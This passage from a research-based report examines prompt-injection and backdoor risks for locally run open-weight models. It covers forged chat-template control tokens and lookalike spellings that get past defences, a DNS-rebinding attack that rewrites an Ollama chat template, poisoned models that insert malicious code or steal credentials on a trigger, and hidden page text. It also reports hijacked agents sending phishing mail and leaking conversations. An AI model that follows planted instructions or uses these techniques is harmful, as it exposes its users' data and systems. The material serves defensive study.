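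An attacker with a copy of the model also knows exactly what the target is. A provider can replace its hosted model overnight and break an attack that worked the day before, but a downloaded file stays the same until its owner replaces it. An instruction that works on Llama 3.1 8B today will probably still work on the same file in two years. This helps the attacker most against a known target, such as a company that has announced which model it runs, or against a model so popular that many visitors to a web page are likely to use it.

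The competition suggests that attacks practised on a free local model often fail against closed ones, since attacks carried over much better from robust models to weaker ones than in the other direction. CAISI, which helped with the analysis, notes in *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* that some families of attacks did work across many models and scenarios. Still, a weak model is a poor practice target for attacks on a strong one, so publishing its weights mainly endangers the people who run that model or a close relative. An attacker who doesn't know which local model will read a page might even do better to practise on a strong closed model, despite having no access to its weights.

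### Comparisons between a service and bare weights

A provider can filter requests before they reach the model and compare them across customers. If the same planted instruction turns up in requests from a thousand people, the provider may notice the pattern, while each person with a local model sees one odd web page. When the provider improves a filter or retrains the model, every customer gets the change automatically. People who host their own model have to build such filters themselves, and they have to hear about a problem before they can fix it.

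This makes many comparisons between closed and open models hard to interpret. In September 2025, CAISI published an evaluation of three models from the Chinese company DeepSeek. Agents running on the most secure of them, R1-0528, were on average 12 times as likely to follow malicious instructions as agents running on the US frontier models tested. In a simulated environment, hijacked agents sent phishing emails, ran malware and passed on login credentials. CAISI's announcement gives the ratio without the underlying rates, so the ratio could mean 1% against 12% or 5% against 60%. The announcement also presents the results as proof that relying on foreign AI is dangerous, which is a broad conclusion to draw from one developer's models.

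According to TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers*, the DeepSeek weights ran locally, so any filters on the company's own service did not apply. The models also have hundreds of billions of parameters, so the ratio is weak evidence about a 4B model on a laptop.

An open-weight model did much better in a more recent evaluation. In its *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026), CAISI placed GLM-5.2, another large Chinese model, in a simulated office with email, calendar events and documents. The test combined four malicious tasks with three places to plant the instructions. For each combination, CAISI used preliminary runs to pick the best of 31 publicly known attacks, then used it in the actual test. None of the selected attacks hijacked GLM-5.2.

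CAISI then ran a program that searched for new attacks tailored to each model, using one malicious task and five independent runs. GLM-5.2 appeared to withstand more rounds of this search than the other open-weight models, but fewer than the closed US models. CAISI tested the closed models with their providers' safeguards on, as the public gets them, and the open-weight models without added safeguards, as someone self-hosting them would get them. This is a fair comparison for someone choosing between a provider's closed model and a self-hosted open-weight one. But it doesn't show whether the open-weight model itself is less robust, because the closed models' results also depend on their providers' safeguards.

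It is also unclear how much those safeguards help against planted instructions. CAISI mentions classifiers for specific domains, and it had to switch safeguards off in its capability tests because they caused refusals. A filter designed to catch questions about hacking may not block an instruction to forward an email. The same uncertainty applies to the games and competitions described earlier. Researchers reached the closed models through their providers, so any lead over open-weight models may be partly due to the provider's service rather than the model itself.

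GLM-5.2's record against the public attacks is good evidence that publishing a model's weights doesn't make it easy to hijack. But CAISI ran it on data-centre hardware, and a small model may not do as well. Rankings also depend heavily on the test. *Chinese open weight AI models cybersecurity risks and rewards*, from the security company F5, gives GLM-5.2 only 46.58 points on F5's security index, compared with 81.13 for the open-weight Qwen3.5-397B-A17B and 93.08 for the closed Claude Sonnet 5. The index combines prompt injection with jailbreaks, so a model may score low partly because it answers harmful questions.

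### Compressing and retraining a model

People who run a model on a laptop often use a slightly altered version of the one its developer tested. To save memory, they quantise it, which means storing each parameter with fewer bits. An 8B model takes about 16 GB at 16 bits per parameter and about 4 GB at four bits. Four bits can distinguish only 16 values, so quantisation slightly changes most parameters and the probabilities the model calculates from them.

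Most of the concern about quantisation is about refusals. *LiteLMGuard* (Nakka, Dani and colleagues, 2025) tested seven quantised small models on smartphones with two sets of harmful instructions, one of 50 and one of 120. Phi-2, RedPajama and InternLM-2.5 gave unsafe answers more than 80% of the time, even to direct requests with no jailbreak. But the experiment compared each quantised model with and without the paper's own filter, not with its uncompressed original, so it can't show how many refusals the compression removed. Some of these models may never have refused much. The paper does cite earlier work on Llama 2 and Vicuna that found lower robustness to hostile inputs at lower precision.

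None of this measures resistance to indirect prompt injection, which is separate from refusing harmful requests. The closest evidence is CAISI's test of an 8-bit version of GLM-5.2, which seems to be what Z.ai serves to its own customers. No public attack hijacked it. So compression to 8 bits needn't destroy a large model's resistance, although a small model at 4 bits has a much smaller margin for loss. CAISI also confirmed that the compressed model reproduced the developer's scores on science and maths tests. Local users often rely on such scores to judge whether a compressed model is good enough, but a model could keep its scores and still lose some resistance to attacks.

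Fine-tuning, or training a finished model further on new examples, can change much more. People use it to teach a model a company's style or a specialised task, or to remove refusals. "Abliteration" is a common technique for removing refusals, and some people share the resulting models online. CAISI warns that anyone who hosts a model can get around its safeguards with such methods, but it didn't test any models altered this way. Removing refusals probably makes planted instructions more dangerous when they involve something plainly harmful, such as malware, but it should matter less for instructions to give a favourable review.

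It is an open question whether harmless fine-tuning, for example on a company's invoices, also weakens a model's resistance to planted instructions. In a small experiment reported by Digital Trends, Katie Paxton-Fear, a cybersecurity lecturer who also works for the software security company Semgrep, fine-tuned an open-weight model to use different JavaScript coding conventions. The model used them even after she explicitly told it not to. If a modest amount of fine-tuning can override a direct request from the user, it could plausibly also override a model's tendency to ignore instructions in web pages. Anyone who fine-tunes a model should therefore repeat the security tests afterwards.

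### Tampered copies

Paxton-Fear then built a backdoor, a harmful behaviour deliberately trained into a model. In July 2026 she showed that ten poisoned training examples were enough to make a model reliably write code with a flaw that lets an attacker run commands on the victim's machine. Digital Trends reports that the work cost less than $100 and took about an hour, and that larger models were easier to compromise than smaller ones. Assodigitale's *Ricercatrice dimostra quanto sia facile avvelenare i modelli AI open-weight* quotes her as writing, "I did a proper backdoor". Neither article names the model or gives a success rate, so "reliably" is hard to assess.

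Other demonstrations make the claim credible. In *The Model That Fixes Your Code Might Hack the Linux Kernel*, Mada used a LoRA adapter, a small set of added parameters, to plant a backdoor in five open-weight models with different architectures. The models inserted malicious code whenever they worked on the targeted software but otherwise behaved normally. Chaos Labs' *We Backdoored an Open Model in One Day* describes a similar attack using Qwen3 0.6B, a model small enough for almost any phone. In *The quietest backdoor runs on your own GPU*, slabb reports that the security company ProjectDiscovery spent less than $50 producing a 7B model that worked normally in a coding agent until a trigger phrase made it steal credentials.

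Unlike indirect prompt injection, a backdoor requires the attacker to get the victim to download the altered model. If the backdoor's trigger is a phrase, an attacker could combine the two methods by putting that phrase on a web page, where it would look harmless to a person and to any filter that searches for instructions. None of these demonstrations tested this combination.

Checking a model before quantising it may not help either. Nakka and colleagues describe an attack, developed by other researchers, in which a model behaves well at full precision and becomes harmful only after quantisation. Many local users download files that a stranger has already quantised, so they never see the original.

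It is unclear how common tampered models are. Trend Micro's *Exploiting Trust in Open-Source AI* cites a count by the software company JFrog, which found malicious code in 400 of more than a million models on the sharing site Hugging Face. That is less than 0.04%, but the count covers malicious code in the files, not harmful behaviour in the weights, which is much harder to find. Downloading from the developer's own page avoids most alterations by strangers, but not backdoors from poisoned data in the original training, which closed models can also have.

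Retraining can also remove some backdoors. Briefly's *AI models can acquire backdoors from surprisingly few malicious documents* describes an experiment in which Anthropic and its partners installed a simple backdoor with 250 bad examples. Training the model on 50 to 100 good examples, which showed it how to ignore the trigger, made the backdoor much weaker, and 2,000 almost eliminated it. Writing those good examples required knowing the trigger, which a user who suspects a downloaded model usually doesn't know.

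### How a web page rewrote a chat template

An attacker may be able to change how a local assistant behaves without altering its weights or getting the model to read anything. *Drive-By Agent Hijacking* (Itach and Luz, 2026) describes how a single visit to a web page could affect every later conversation. Itach and Luz, who found the flaw while at Oasis Security, published it in August 2026. It affects NemoClaw, an NVIDIA tool that runs the OpenClaw assistant in a sandbox, an isolated environment with limited access to the rest of the computer.

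In this set-up, the model runs outside the sandbox under Ollama, a popular program for serving models locally. Ollama doesn't require a password. By default, it accepts connections only from the same computer, and it checks both which website a request comes from and which address the request names. The sandbox couldn't reach Ollama under these settings, so NemoClaw configured Ollama to accept connections through every network interface, which also turned off the address check. SiliconANGLE points out that other devices on the same network could then connect directly, while NemoClaw's installation message implied that only the user's own machine could reach Ollama.

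The remaining check fails against DNS rebinding. The attacker's domain name first leads the victim's browser to the attacker's server and then, moments later, to the victim's own computer. Because the name hasn't changed, the browser treats both as the same website and lets the attacker's page send commands to Ollama. The page could then list the installed models, delete them or replace their settings.

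Itach and Luz altered the model's chat template rather than adding a hidden system prompt, because OpenClaw sends its own system prompt, which overrides the stored one. Their template kept all the normal formatting but added the attacker's text to every system message, so the model received that text as though it came from the assistant's developer. In their demonstration, the assistant answered a question normally, the user opened the web page, and the next answer to the same question contained the researchers' marker.

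A more robust model would probably have made little difference, because the attacker's words arrive where legitimate instructions go, so the attack doesn't depend on the model mistaking page text for a request. The sandbox helps only partly, since an assistant with access to a company's code or messages can misuse that access from inside it.

NSFOCUS's *AI Security Incident Case* rates the flaw's severity at 8.1 out of 10 and reports no known attacks when Oasis disclosed it. The cause was NemoClaw's configuration, which in effect switched off a protection against a known attack. A standard Ollama installation still has both checks. NCC Group's *Technical Advisory Ollama DNS Rebinding Attack CVE-2024-28224* describes an earlier version of the same browser attack, which Ollama fixed in release 0.1.29.

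Itach and Luz say that the assistant can't detect the altered template. The computer's owner probably can, by saving the original and comparing it with the current template from time to time, although few people would think to do so. Ollama returns a model's template on request, which is also how an attacker would copy the original before altering it.

### What the owner of a local model gains

The main attraction of a local model is that prompts and documents don't have to go to a provider. That protects them from the provider's staff, a breach of its servers and changes to its privacy policy. It doesn't stop an assistant with internet access from sending the documents to an attacker.

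Fine-tuning a model on private data can also expose that data. Zhang, Sun and colleagues showed that the publisher of an open-weight model can train in a backdoor that later lets the publisher extract a user's fine-tuning data. They tested four models with 3 to 32 billion parameters. The publisher only needs to query the fine-tuned model, so the danger is greatest for a business that trains a model on customer records and then offers it as a public chatbot. The publisher can't query a model that runs only on a laptop outsiders can't reach.

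Having the weights also allows defences that customers of a closed service can't build. The classifier that Yu and colleagues trained to distinguish requests from quoted material needs the model's internal state, which providers don't normally expose. An owner can retrain a model to ignore instructions in page text, or change the tokenizer so that a page can't forge the control tokens that separate turns. The owner can also keep the same version for years, so a security test from January still applies in June. An attack developed in January can also keep working until the owner chooses to change the model.

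Inspecting a model's weights gives a defender limited help. Semgrep's researchers, quoted in Dir.bg's *Отравянето на отворени AI модели струва под 100 долара*, say that even with public weights there is almost no way to predict how a model will behave. Traditional software is easier to analyse because specialists can reconstruct what a program does from its compiled form. Microsoft is more hopeful. Its *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) reports several characteristic properties of backdoored language models and presents them as the groundwork for a practical scanner of open-weight models. Such a scanner looks for deliberate tampering, so even a good one wouldn't reveal whether an untampered model follows instructions in web pages.

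All of this takes time and expertise. A company with a machine-learning team may well be able to make a local model safer than the version it downloaded. Someone who starts a local server with a single command could take the same steps but is unlikely to. An attacker can download that person's model file the same day.

### The same weakness in the cloud and on the device

*Indirect Prompt Injection remains a fundamental security challenge for AI*, published by the browser company Brave in June 2026, compares attacks on a cloud product and a local one. The cloud product was Mozilla's Tabstack, which browses the web for AI agents. When Brave asked it to summarise a page that contained hidden instructions, Tabstack went to another website and submitted a form containing the user's request and the rest of the conversation. It never produced the summary. Tabstack had an optional setting for restricting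 the agent's behaviour, but it was off by default, so using a hosted service didn't mean that its protections were active.

The local product was Cotypist, which runs entirely on a Mac and suggests the next words as the user types. Keeping the data on the device did not stop the model from following an instruction that Brave had planted in a local document. When the user then typed about the weather in London, Cotypist suggested "BANANA". Brave also got it to suggest the user's login credentials in the middle of a text.

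These are single demonstrations, so they don't show which product is easier to attack. Brave says that local models are at higher risk because they are usually less powerful, but it didn't test this, and the evidence on size is mixed. The difference in harm is clearer, because Cotypist can't act on its own and the user has to press Tab to accept a suggestion, whereas Tabstack sent the conversation to the attacker without asking anyone. If Cotypist had been able to open websites and submit forms, running the model on the user's own Mac would not have prevented the same theft.

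The hosted product did have an advantage once Brave had reported the problem, because a fix to a hosted service can protect every customer at once. Mozilla confirmed a fix 19 days after the report. Cotypist's developers confirmed the problem in their software within a day, but people who run software on their own machines generally have to install an update before a fix can protect them.

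## Forged conversation markers in web text

Itach and Luz needed access to the victim's model server to insert text into a system message. Without that access, an attacker can sometimes get a similar result by writing the chat template's markers on a web page, because many programs convert those strings into the same control tokens that separate real turns. The owner of a local model can prevent this conversion completely, but the text of a forged marker can still mislead the model.

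### How a string on a page becomes a control token

A control token has a number, which the model receives, and a published string, usually a short word in angle brackets, which appears in the chat template. Most programs first fill in the template, which produces one long text containing the markers, the user's request and the page. They then pass this text to the tokenizer, which replaces each marker string with its control token and splits the rest into ordinary tokens. The text contains no record of which markers came from the template and which came from the page.

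Write S, U and M for the control tokens that open a system, user and model turn, and E for the one that ends a turn. With the system text s, the request u and the page text d, the model should receive

S s E U u d E M.

Now suppose the page consists of some ordinary text d₁, the strings for E and S, and the attacker's instruction x. The model receives

S s E U u d₁ E S x E M.

When web text contains forged conversation markers, the user's turn ends early and the attacker's text that follows appears to be in a system turn. Nothing in the token sequence distinguishes the forged system marker from the real one.

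Willison (2024), in *SQL injection-like attack on LLMs with special tokens*, gives a harmless example from Microsoft's Phi-3-mini. The usual encoding turns the marker for the model's turn into a single control token, number 32001. With the split_special_tokens option on, the same characters become six ordinary tokens. Willison was relaying a warning from the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, who compared the problem to SQL injection, an attack in which a website runs text from a form as a database command.

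*ChatInject* (Chang, Jun and Lee, 2025) measured how much forged markers help an attacker. It used AgentDojo and a similar test, InjecAgent, which gives a model a simulated tool result containing a planted instruction and records whether the model calls the tool the attacker wants. Across six large open-weight models, wrapping the instruction in the model's own template raised the average attack success rate from 5.18% to 32.05% in AgentDojo and from 15.13% to 45.90% in InjecAgent. With an invented conversation in which the assistant had already agreed to the request, the rate in InjecAgent reached 52.33%. The effect depended on the template. In InjecAgent, the success rate rose from 0% to 57.3% for GLM-4.5, but by only 1.2 points for Grok-2, whose template has weak markers.

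### Which tokenizers accept forged markers

In *Nameless Tokenization*, Yang, Jang and Lim (2026) took the 400 most downloaded text-generation models on a public hub and tested the 256 that had a chat template and a loadable tokenizer. In all 256, some string in a user message became a control token. The problem remained in 99.6% of the tokenizers when Yang and colleagues used the standard function for filling in a template, which Willison had hoped would prevent it.

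With split_special_tokens switched on, as is usually advised, 56.6% of the tokenizers still let a forged marker through. The option covers only the tokens listed as special in a model's configuration file, and developers often leave out the markers for tool calls, tool results and reasoning, which agents depend on when they read web pages through a tool.

| Family | Tokenizers tested | Still open to forgery with the option on |
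|---|---|---|
| Qwen | 59 | 84.7% |
| Nvidia | 11 | 81.8% |
| DeepSeek | 18 | 72.2% |
| IBM | 6 | 50.0% |
| AllenAI | 4 | 25.0% |
| Microsoft | 10 | 20.0% |
| Meta | 8 | 0.0% |
| Google | 5 | 0.0% |
| OpenAI | 3 | 0.0% |
| Other | 132 | 50.8% |
| All | 256 | 56.6% |

The option seems to be enough for Llama and Gemma but not for most Qwen models. *Same Bytes, Different Authority* (Zhan, Song and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar result from a different count. It groups 400 popular chat models into 67 tokenizer configurations, and 33 of these, covering 255 models, left tool or reasoning markers open. Qwen3.5 4B and 9B were among those 255.

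A marker string can also do damage without an instruction. Rapid7, a security company, lists a flaw in vLLM, a widely used program for serving models. In versions from 0.6.1 up to the fix in 0.20.0, text containing the marker for an image could crash the program if no image was attached. According to OSV, a public database of software flaws, a single request could cause the crash, and some servers ran at reduced capacity until someone restarted them. OSV's example is a typed request, but a batch pipeline that pasted page text into its requests could presumably trigger the same error.

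### The same text with different tokens

Chang and colleagues compared instructions with and without markers, so their attacks differed in both text and tokens. Zhan and colleagues separated the two by giving a model the same forged markers as either control tokens or ordinary tokens, in prompts with identical text. The forged text closed the tool result, opened a system turn with the attacker's instruction, and then opened a new user turn.

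Ordinary tokens make the prompt slightly longer, and the extra length could affect the model. Zhan and colleagues therefore split some ordinary words elsewhere in the control-token version into smaller pieces, so that both versions were the same length. The added length made almost no difference to the attacks. The table shows attack success on 400 InjecAgent cases in which the attacker wanted the model to call a harmful tool. The last column gives the difference for another 400 cases in which the attacker wanted to steal data.

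| Model | Plain role labels | Markers as ordinary tokens | Markers as control tokens | Difference (points) | Difference for data theft (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 20.4% | 75.3% | 83.4% | 8.1 | 0.5 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 51.6% | 39.7% | 97.8% | 58.2 | 50.2 |
| GLM-4.5 | 0.0% | 11.1% | 71.1% | 60.0 | 65.5 |
| Seed-OSS-36B | 31.1% | 26.2% | 84.8% | 58.6 | 39.3 |

Encoding the forged markers as ordinary tokens, with nothing else changed, lowered attack success by 39 to 66 points on three of the four model families. On Llama 3.1 8B, attacks with markers encoded this way succeeded less often than attacks with plain labels such as the word "System".

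Qwen3-8B is different because it seems to detect a new turn from the text itself. When Zhan and colleagues switched off its reasoning, attack success with ordinary tokens fell to 35.8%, and the gap between control tokens and ordinary tokens grew from 8 points to 50. Blocking control tokens would therefore help much more when someone turns reasoning off to get faster answers on a laptop.

The likely cause is training. A model learns a list of numbers, called a vector, for every token in its vocabulary. During the training that turns a raw model into an assistant, control tokens appear only where a turn really begins or ends, so their vectors can become a signal that new instructions are coming. Zhan and colleagues compared three assistants with the raw models behind them and found that all three assistants, but none of the raw models, preferred the control tokens to the same markers written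 as ordinary text.

The effect also appeared in AgentDojo, where an attack counts as successful only if the attacker's whole task is completed. Blocking the control tokens lowered attack success by 10.3 points on Qwen3-8B. In the banking tasks, the attack success rate on Llama 3.1 8B fell from 22.5% to 6.7%, while the share of legitimate tasks the model completed barely changed.

Zhan and colleagues also tested a forged block built entirely from tool markers that split_special_tokens doesn't cover. The attack succeeded 9.4 to 19.9 points more often when these markers were control tokens, depending on the model. But it succeeded 18 to 51 points less often than a forged system turn, which the option does block.

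### How nameless tokenization works

Yang and colleagues propose a way to encode prompts so that no text from outside can become a control token. They call it nameless tokenization because, for the part of the program that encodes messages, the control tokens no longer have names. It has four steps:

1. Copy the tokenizer and empty the table that links marker strings to control tokens. The copy can still encode any text, but only as ordinary tokens.
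2. Fill in the chat template with a placeholder where each message belongs. Every marker in the result must then come from the template.
3. Cut the result at those markers and write their control tokens directly, as numbers.
4. Put the messages back in place of the placeholders, and encode everything between the control tokens with the copy from step 1.

Let C be the set of control tokens and E꜀(t) the set of tokens that the copy produces from a text t. Then

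E꜀(t) ∩ C = ∅ for every t.

This doesn't depend on a list of known attacks, so it also holds for new strings. Yang and colleagues tested it on 16,415 marker strings altered with changes such as different capitals, invisible characters and unusual Unicode forms. With normal encoding, 27.3% of the strings produced a control token. With split_special_tokens on, 5.1% still did, and with nameless tokenization none did.

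The model stays the same, and so does its input on ordinary pages. In the tests, every attack-free prompt produced the same tokens as before. Zhan and colleagues built a very similar encoder and found no changed tokens in 545 harmless tool results from AgentDojo.

Someone who writes their own version of such an encoder could easily get it wrong. Zhan and colleagues describe a shortcut that calls the innermost part of the tokenizer directly. It seems to work on marker strings, but it drops leading spaces, loses some accents and returns nothing for emoji. A few models, such as Kimi K2, also keep some control tokens in the ordinary part of the vocabulary, so emptying the table isn't enough for them.

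### Why the benefit depends on the system message

In their main test, Yang and colleagues found a much smaller benefit from nameless tokenization than Zhan and colleagues did. They gave five models short texts to classify or answer questions about, with a planted instruction to reply with a certain code. The attack closed the real user turn, added a short fake reply, and then gave the instruction in a forged user turn. It succeeded 99.9% of the time with control tokens and 92.8% with nameless tokenization, a difference of 7.1 percentage points.

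The attack was too easy for the control tokens to matter much. The system message described the task but didn't warn the model about instructions in the text. Without any markers, the planted instruction worked 62.4% of the time. The text of the forged markers raised this by 30.4 percentage points to 92.8%, so the control tokens could add at most 7.2 points.

Yang and colleagues then added a warning to the system message that the user's message was data and that the model should ignore any instructions inside it. The results changed completely on some models:

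| Model | Plain instruction | Forged user turn, control tokens | Forged user turn, nameless tokenization |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 4.1% | 98.3% | 50.0% |
| Ministral 3 8B | 0.0% | 99.0% | 23.3% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 0.0% | 8.1% | 2.4% |
| Qwen3.8 27B | 65.2% | 45.9% | 41.2% |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 99.0% | 98.3% | 100.0% |

On the two small models, the warning stopped almost every plain instruction but almost no forged turns. A forged marker appears to end the message the warning covers, so the model probably treats the next sentence as a new request. Once the marker is ordinary text, the sentence stays inside the message and the warning applies again, at least some of the time.

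The warning had no effect on GPT-OSS 20B, and nameless tokenization had nothing to protect in that model. On Qwen3.8 27B, the improvement was in forged tool results, where the rate fell from 53.4% to 0.7%. A user who switches to nameless tokenization should therefore also add a warning to the system message and test both on the model they use.

### Deleting, masking or escaping the markers

A simpler approach is to change the marker strings in a page before tokenizing it. Yang and colleagues tested three versions. Stripping deletes the strings, masking replaces them with a placeholder, and escaping swaps their characters for similar-looking ones.

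All three damage pages that contain markers for legitimate reasons, such as chat template documentation, a programmer's forum question or a log file. To measure this, Yang and colleagues gave the models 200 questions that required them to copy a block of text containing markers, name the first marker, count the markers or black them out. The table lists these scores alongside average attack success under the system message that contains no warning.

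| Treatment | Forged user turn | Forged system turn | Forged tool result | Marker questions answered correctly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 99.9% | 46.9% | 33.1% | 8.5% |
| Stripping | 74.6% | 64.5% | 34.0% | 2.2% |
| Masking | 77.8% | 61.8% | 64.4% | 23.0% |
| Escaping | 94.7% | 59.7% | 23.8% | 24.1% |
| Nameless tokenization | 92.8% | 68.0% | 7.4% | 59.9% |

Nameless tokenization preserves the text best. Untreated text scores badly because a model that copies a marker produces the real control token and may end its answer. It's unclear how often this matters, since Yang and colleagues didn't measure how common pages containing these markers are. A pipeline that reads hotel reviews would rarely process one.

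The best defense depends on the attack, so the choice is less clear than the paper's recommendation of nameless tokenization as the default suggests. Stripping worked better against forged user turns, even with the warning in the system message. With that warning, attacks on Ministral 3 8B succeeded 0.7% of the time after stripping and 23.3% with nameless tokenization, while on Llama 3.1 8B the rates were 45.3% and 50.0%. Stripping removes the misleading text as well as the control token. But it did nothing against forged tool results, where nameless tokenization was by far the best defense. That comparison covers only the two models whose templates have a tool turn, and nearly all of the improvement came from Qwen3.8 27B.

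Masking can make a failed attack succeed. On Ministral 3 8B, forged system turns and forged tool results never worked on untreated text, but both worked 76.7% of the time after masking. The placeholders may still look like a boundary between turns.

A user who doesn't need the markers could strip the known ones and then encode the remaining text with nameless tokenization, which would catch any spelling missing from the list of markers. Yang and colleagues didn't test this combination.

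### What local software does now

According to OpenClaw's *Prompt injection*, the assistant strips the role and turn markers of Qwen, Llama, Gemma, Mistral, Phi and GPT-OSS from web pages, emails and files before the model reads them. The page explains that self-hosted servers such as vLLM and LM Studio sometimes turn these strings into control tokens, whereas OpenAI and Anthropic already clean the requests they receive.

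OpenClaw's marker stripping is a sensible default for people who would never change a tokenizer themselves. But it protects only the models on its list, and DeepSeek isn't mentioned. The description also covers only role and turn markers, so the tool markers that cause most of the trouble with Qwen may still get through. OpenClaw recommends server settings that split or escape special tokens, where such settings are available. It says stripping closes one specific bypass and that sandboxing and limits on tools are still needed.

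llama.cpp, a popular program for running models on ordinary computers, has a feature closer to nameless tokenization. Its template engine can label each piece of the finished prompt as coming from the template or from user input. The server program can then refuse to turn marker strings from the input into control tokens. The engine only supplies the labels, and the software that calls it has to switch them on and act on them. Its documentation also warns that a space added by the template gets its own token, which can slightly change how the next word is encoded. Nameless tokenization avoids this by encoding template text and message text together.

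### Attacks that still work

Nameless tokenization can make one kind of attack, the forged system turn, more effective. In the tests without a warning, its average success rate rose from 46.9% to 68.0%, with the largest increase on Llama 3.1 8B, from 25.7% to 90.9%. Yang and colleagues explain that the attacker's text now stays inside the user's turn, where these models are apparently more likely to follow it than in a second system turn. The rate fell on Qwen3.8 27B, from 100% to 71.3%, and barely changed on GPT-OSS 20B.

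Zhan and colleagues found the opposite on the same Llama model: blocking the control tokens cut forged system turns from about 98% to 40%. They put the forged text in a tool result and asked for a tool call, while Yang and colleagues put it in the user's message and asked for a code. So the position of the page text in the prompt may decide whether blocking the tokens helps or hurts. A program that pastes pages into the user's turn is closer to Yang and colleagues' set-up, where blocking hurt. Yang and colleagues didn't report forged system turns with the warning added, the combination a careful user would run.

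An attacker can also use misspelled markers, which never become control tokens. In the tests without a warning, these succeeded 93.0% of the time with or without nameless tokenization. With the warning, they succeeded 54.1% of the time on Llama 3.1 8B and about 23% on Ministral 3 8B. These rates are almost the same as those for real markers under nameless tokenization, which in effect turns a real marker into a lookalike.

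An attacker can find better lookalikes by testing many spellings. Zhan and colleagues tried between 115 and 133 alternative spellings on each model, chose the one that worked best on practice cases and tested it on new cases. Against an encoder that blocked all control tokens, the chosen spelling succeeded 92.2% of the time on Llama 3.1 8B, compared with 98.0% for the best attack without the defence. On the other three models, the chosen spellings came within 2 to 12 percentage points of the undefended rate.

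On three of the four models, the winning spelling used ordinary tokens that didn't look like a marker but had vectors close to those of the control tokens. Finding such tokens requires the model's weights. An attacker without the weights could still think up spellings that changed only the marker's characters, but on Llama 3.1 8B these reached just 50% to 59% in the practice round. Having a copy of the model therefore gained this attacker more than 30 points.

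The change had almost no effect on plain-language instructions, which worked 62.5% of the time before it and 62.4% after, because an instruction to drop the task and reply with a code doesn't need a forged turn. Stopping such instructions takes other measures, such as cleaning the page text or training the model to treat it as data.

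## Cleaning and screening pages before the model reads them

A program can clean or screen a page before a model reads it. Cleaning removes material, such as hidden text, and passes on the rest. Screening either passes on the whole page or rejects it. Both can stop a plain-language instruction that contains no forged markers, but wrongly rejecting a harmless page loses all of its content, whereas a cleaning mistake may lose only a sentence.

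### Removing text that people can't see

Most programs already clean pages a little by extracting the text from the HTML and discarding the rest. *Hidden prompts in web content* (Saxton, 2026) describes a small test of how much this removes. Saxton published a fake council page about bin collections that contained six instructions for AI assistants, five of them hidden.

| Where the instruction was | Survived text extraction | Visible in a browser |
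|---|---|---|
| HTML comment | No | No |
| Alternative text of an image | No | No |
| Block that the styling switched off | Yes | No |
| White text on a white background | Yes | No |
| Element one pixel in size | Yes | No |
| Note addressed to AI assistants | Yes | Yes |

A person would have read that the service cost £52 a year. A few lines further down, the extracted text also contained a request to say that the service was free. Saxton's assistant, which is built on Claude, reported the four surviving instructions as untrusted text and ignored them, but a small model might have followed them.

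An extractor ignores styling, so it keeps most of the hidden words but drops the evidence that they were hidden. This would explain why models obeyed planted instructions most often on plain text, even though extraction removes some of those instructions. If the program first opens the page in a browser and keeps only what a person could see, the result is also plain text, but without the hidden words. On Saxton's page, this would have left only the visible note.

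To determine which instructions a person could see, Khodayari and colleagues opened the pages in an automated browser, waited 30 seconds for their scripts to finish, and inspected the element around each instruction. Low contrast between text and background hid 2,397 instances, other elements covered 1,860, and 1,358 were in extremely small type. Only 281 used the standard styling commands for hiding an element, so a filter that looks only for those commands would miss most of the hidden text.

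Some of the team's rules would delete legitimate text if a cleaning program copied them. The team counted text as hidden if its contrast ratio was below 4.5, the usual minimum for accessible web design, but many websites use paler grey text than that. They also counted as hidden 1,802 instances that lay outside the visible part of the window, where most of a long article sits until the reader scrolls down.

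Even so, a visible-text filter would have removed at least the 87% of instructions in their collection that were invisible to people. The main drawback is the time it takes. At 30 seconds a page, one browser would need 347 days to process a million pages, and 50 browsers would need about a week. A shorter wait is faster but may miss content that loads late. The browser also runs the page's scripts, and Itach and Luz showed that a script can rewrite a local model's chat template, so the browser should run somewhere that can't reach the model server.

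### Metadata, odd characters, long pages and unknown sites

Dropping headers, comments and metadata is easy and removes many planted instructions. Nearly all the header instructions Khodayari and colleagues found were in two invented fields, X-AI and X-LLM, which no ordinary summary needs. Many shops put structured prices and ratings in metadata, but a batch pipeline can read those fields with ordinary code and keep them out of the model's context.

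Unicode, the standard that assigns numbers to characters, includes some characters with no visible shape. An attacker can insert these into a word so that a keyword search misses it. One set of invisible characters has a counterpart for every letter of the English alphabet, so an attacker can hide a whole sentence inside a visible paragraph. Checking the styling won't find the sentence, because the styling is normal.

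Normalisation replaces variant characters with standard ones. A common version called NFKC turns the wide letters used in East Asian typesetting into ordinary letters, but it doesn't delete invisible characters or change Cyrillic letters that look like Latin ones. Those need separate rules, and deleting invisible characters can break Persian spelling and some emoji. NFKC also turns 10² into 102, which could corrupt a database of measurements. A program should normalise the text before it strips forged conversation markers, because a marker written in wide characters can become a real one during normalisation.

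Limiting the length of a page offers little protection against planted instructions. *The Open Source AI Security Series*, Jekels's guide to securing applications built on local models, suggests a limit of around 200 characters for what a user types into a chatbot. That is too short for a web page but long enough for most planted instructions. A generous limit is still useful because it stops a huge page from filling the context window.

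Allowing only listed sites works well for a pipeline with a few known sources. It keeps out the scam pages that attackers push up the search rankings, but a legitimate site can still publish content from other people that has instructions in it. In the Common Crawl part of the study by Khodayari and colleagues, 17.6% of the instructions were in third-party content such as job advertisements, on only 25 hosts. Another 1.8% were in comments and other user posts.

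### Keyword rules

This cleaning does not remove visible instructions, so the program also needs a way to detect them. The simplest detector searches for typical phrases. The study by Khodayari and colleagues, which covered 1.2 billion pages, also serves as a test of this method. They considered trained detectors too expensive at that scale and used an algorithm that searches for all of their phrases in a single pass over the text. It matched 20,350 pages, of which 9,676 (48%) contained a planted instruction.

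The other 10,674 pages amount to about nine false alarms per million pages read. Trained detectors have far higher false-alarm rates in the tests below. But the catch rate is unknown, because the researchers only know about instructions that their phrases matched. An attacker can avoid the list by rewording the demand or writing it in another language.

Jaiswal and colleagues tested five simple defences on models of 1 to 4 billion parameters, and filtering the input by keywords and patterns was the weakest. With this filter in place, Llama 3.2 3B still produced forbidden material for about 42% of the prompts. These prompts were elaborate jailbreaks typed directly into the model, and the stock phrases on most web pages are much easier to match.

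### Small trained classifiers

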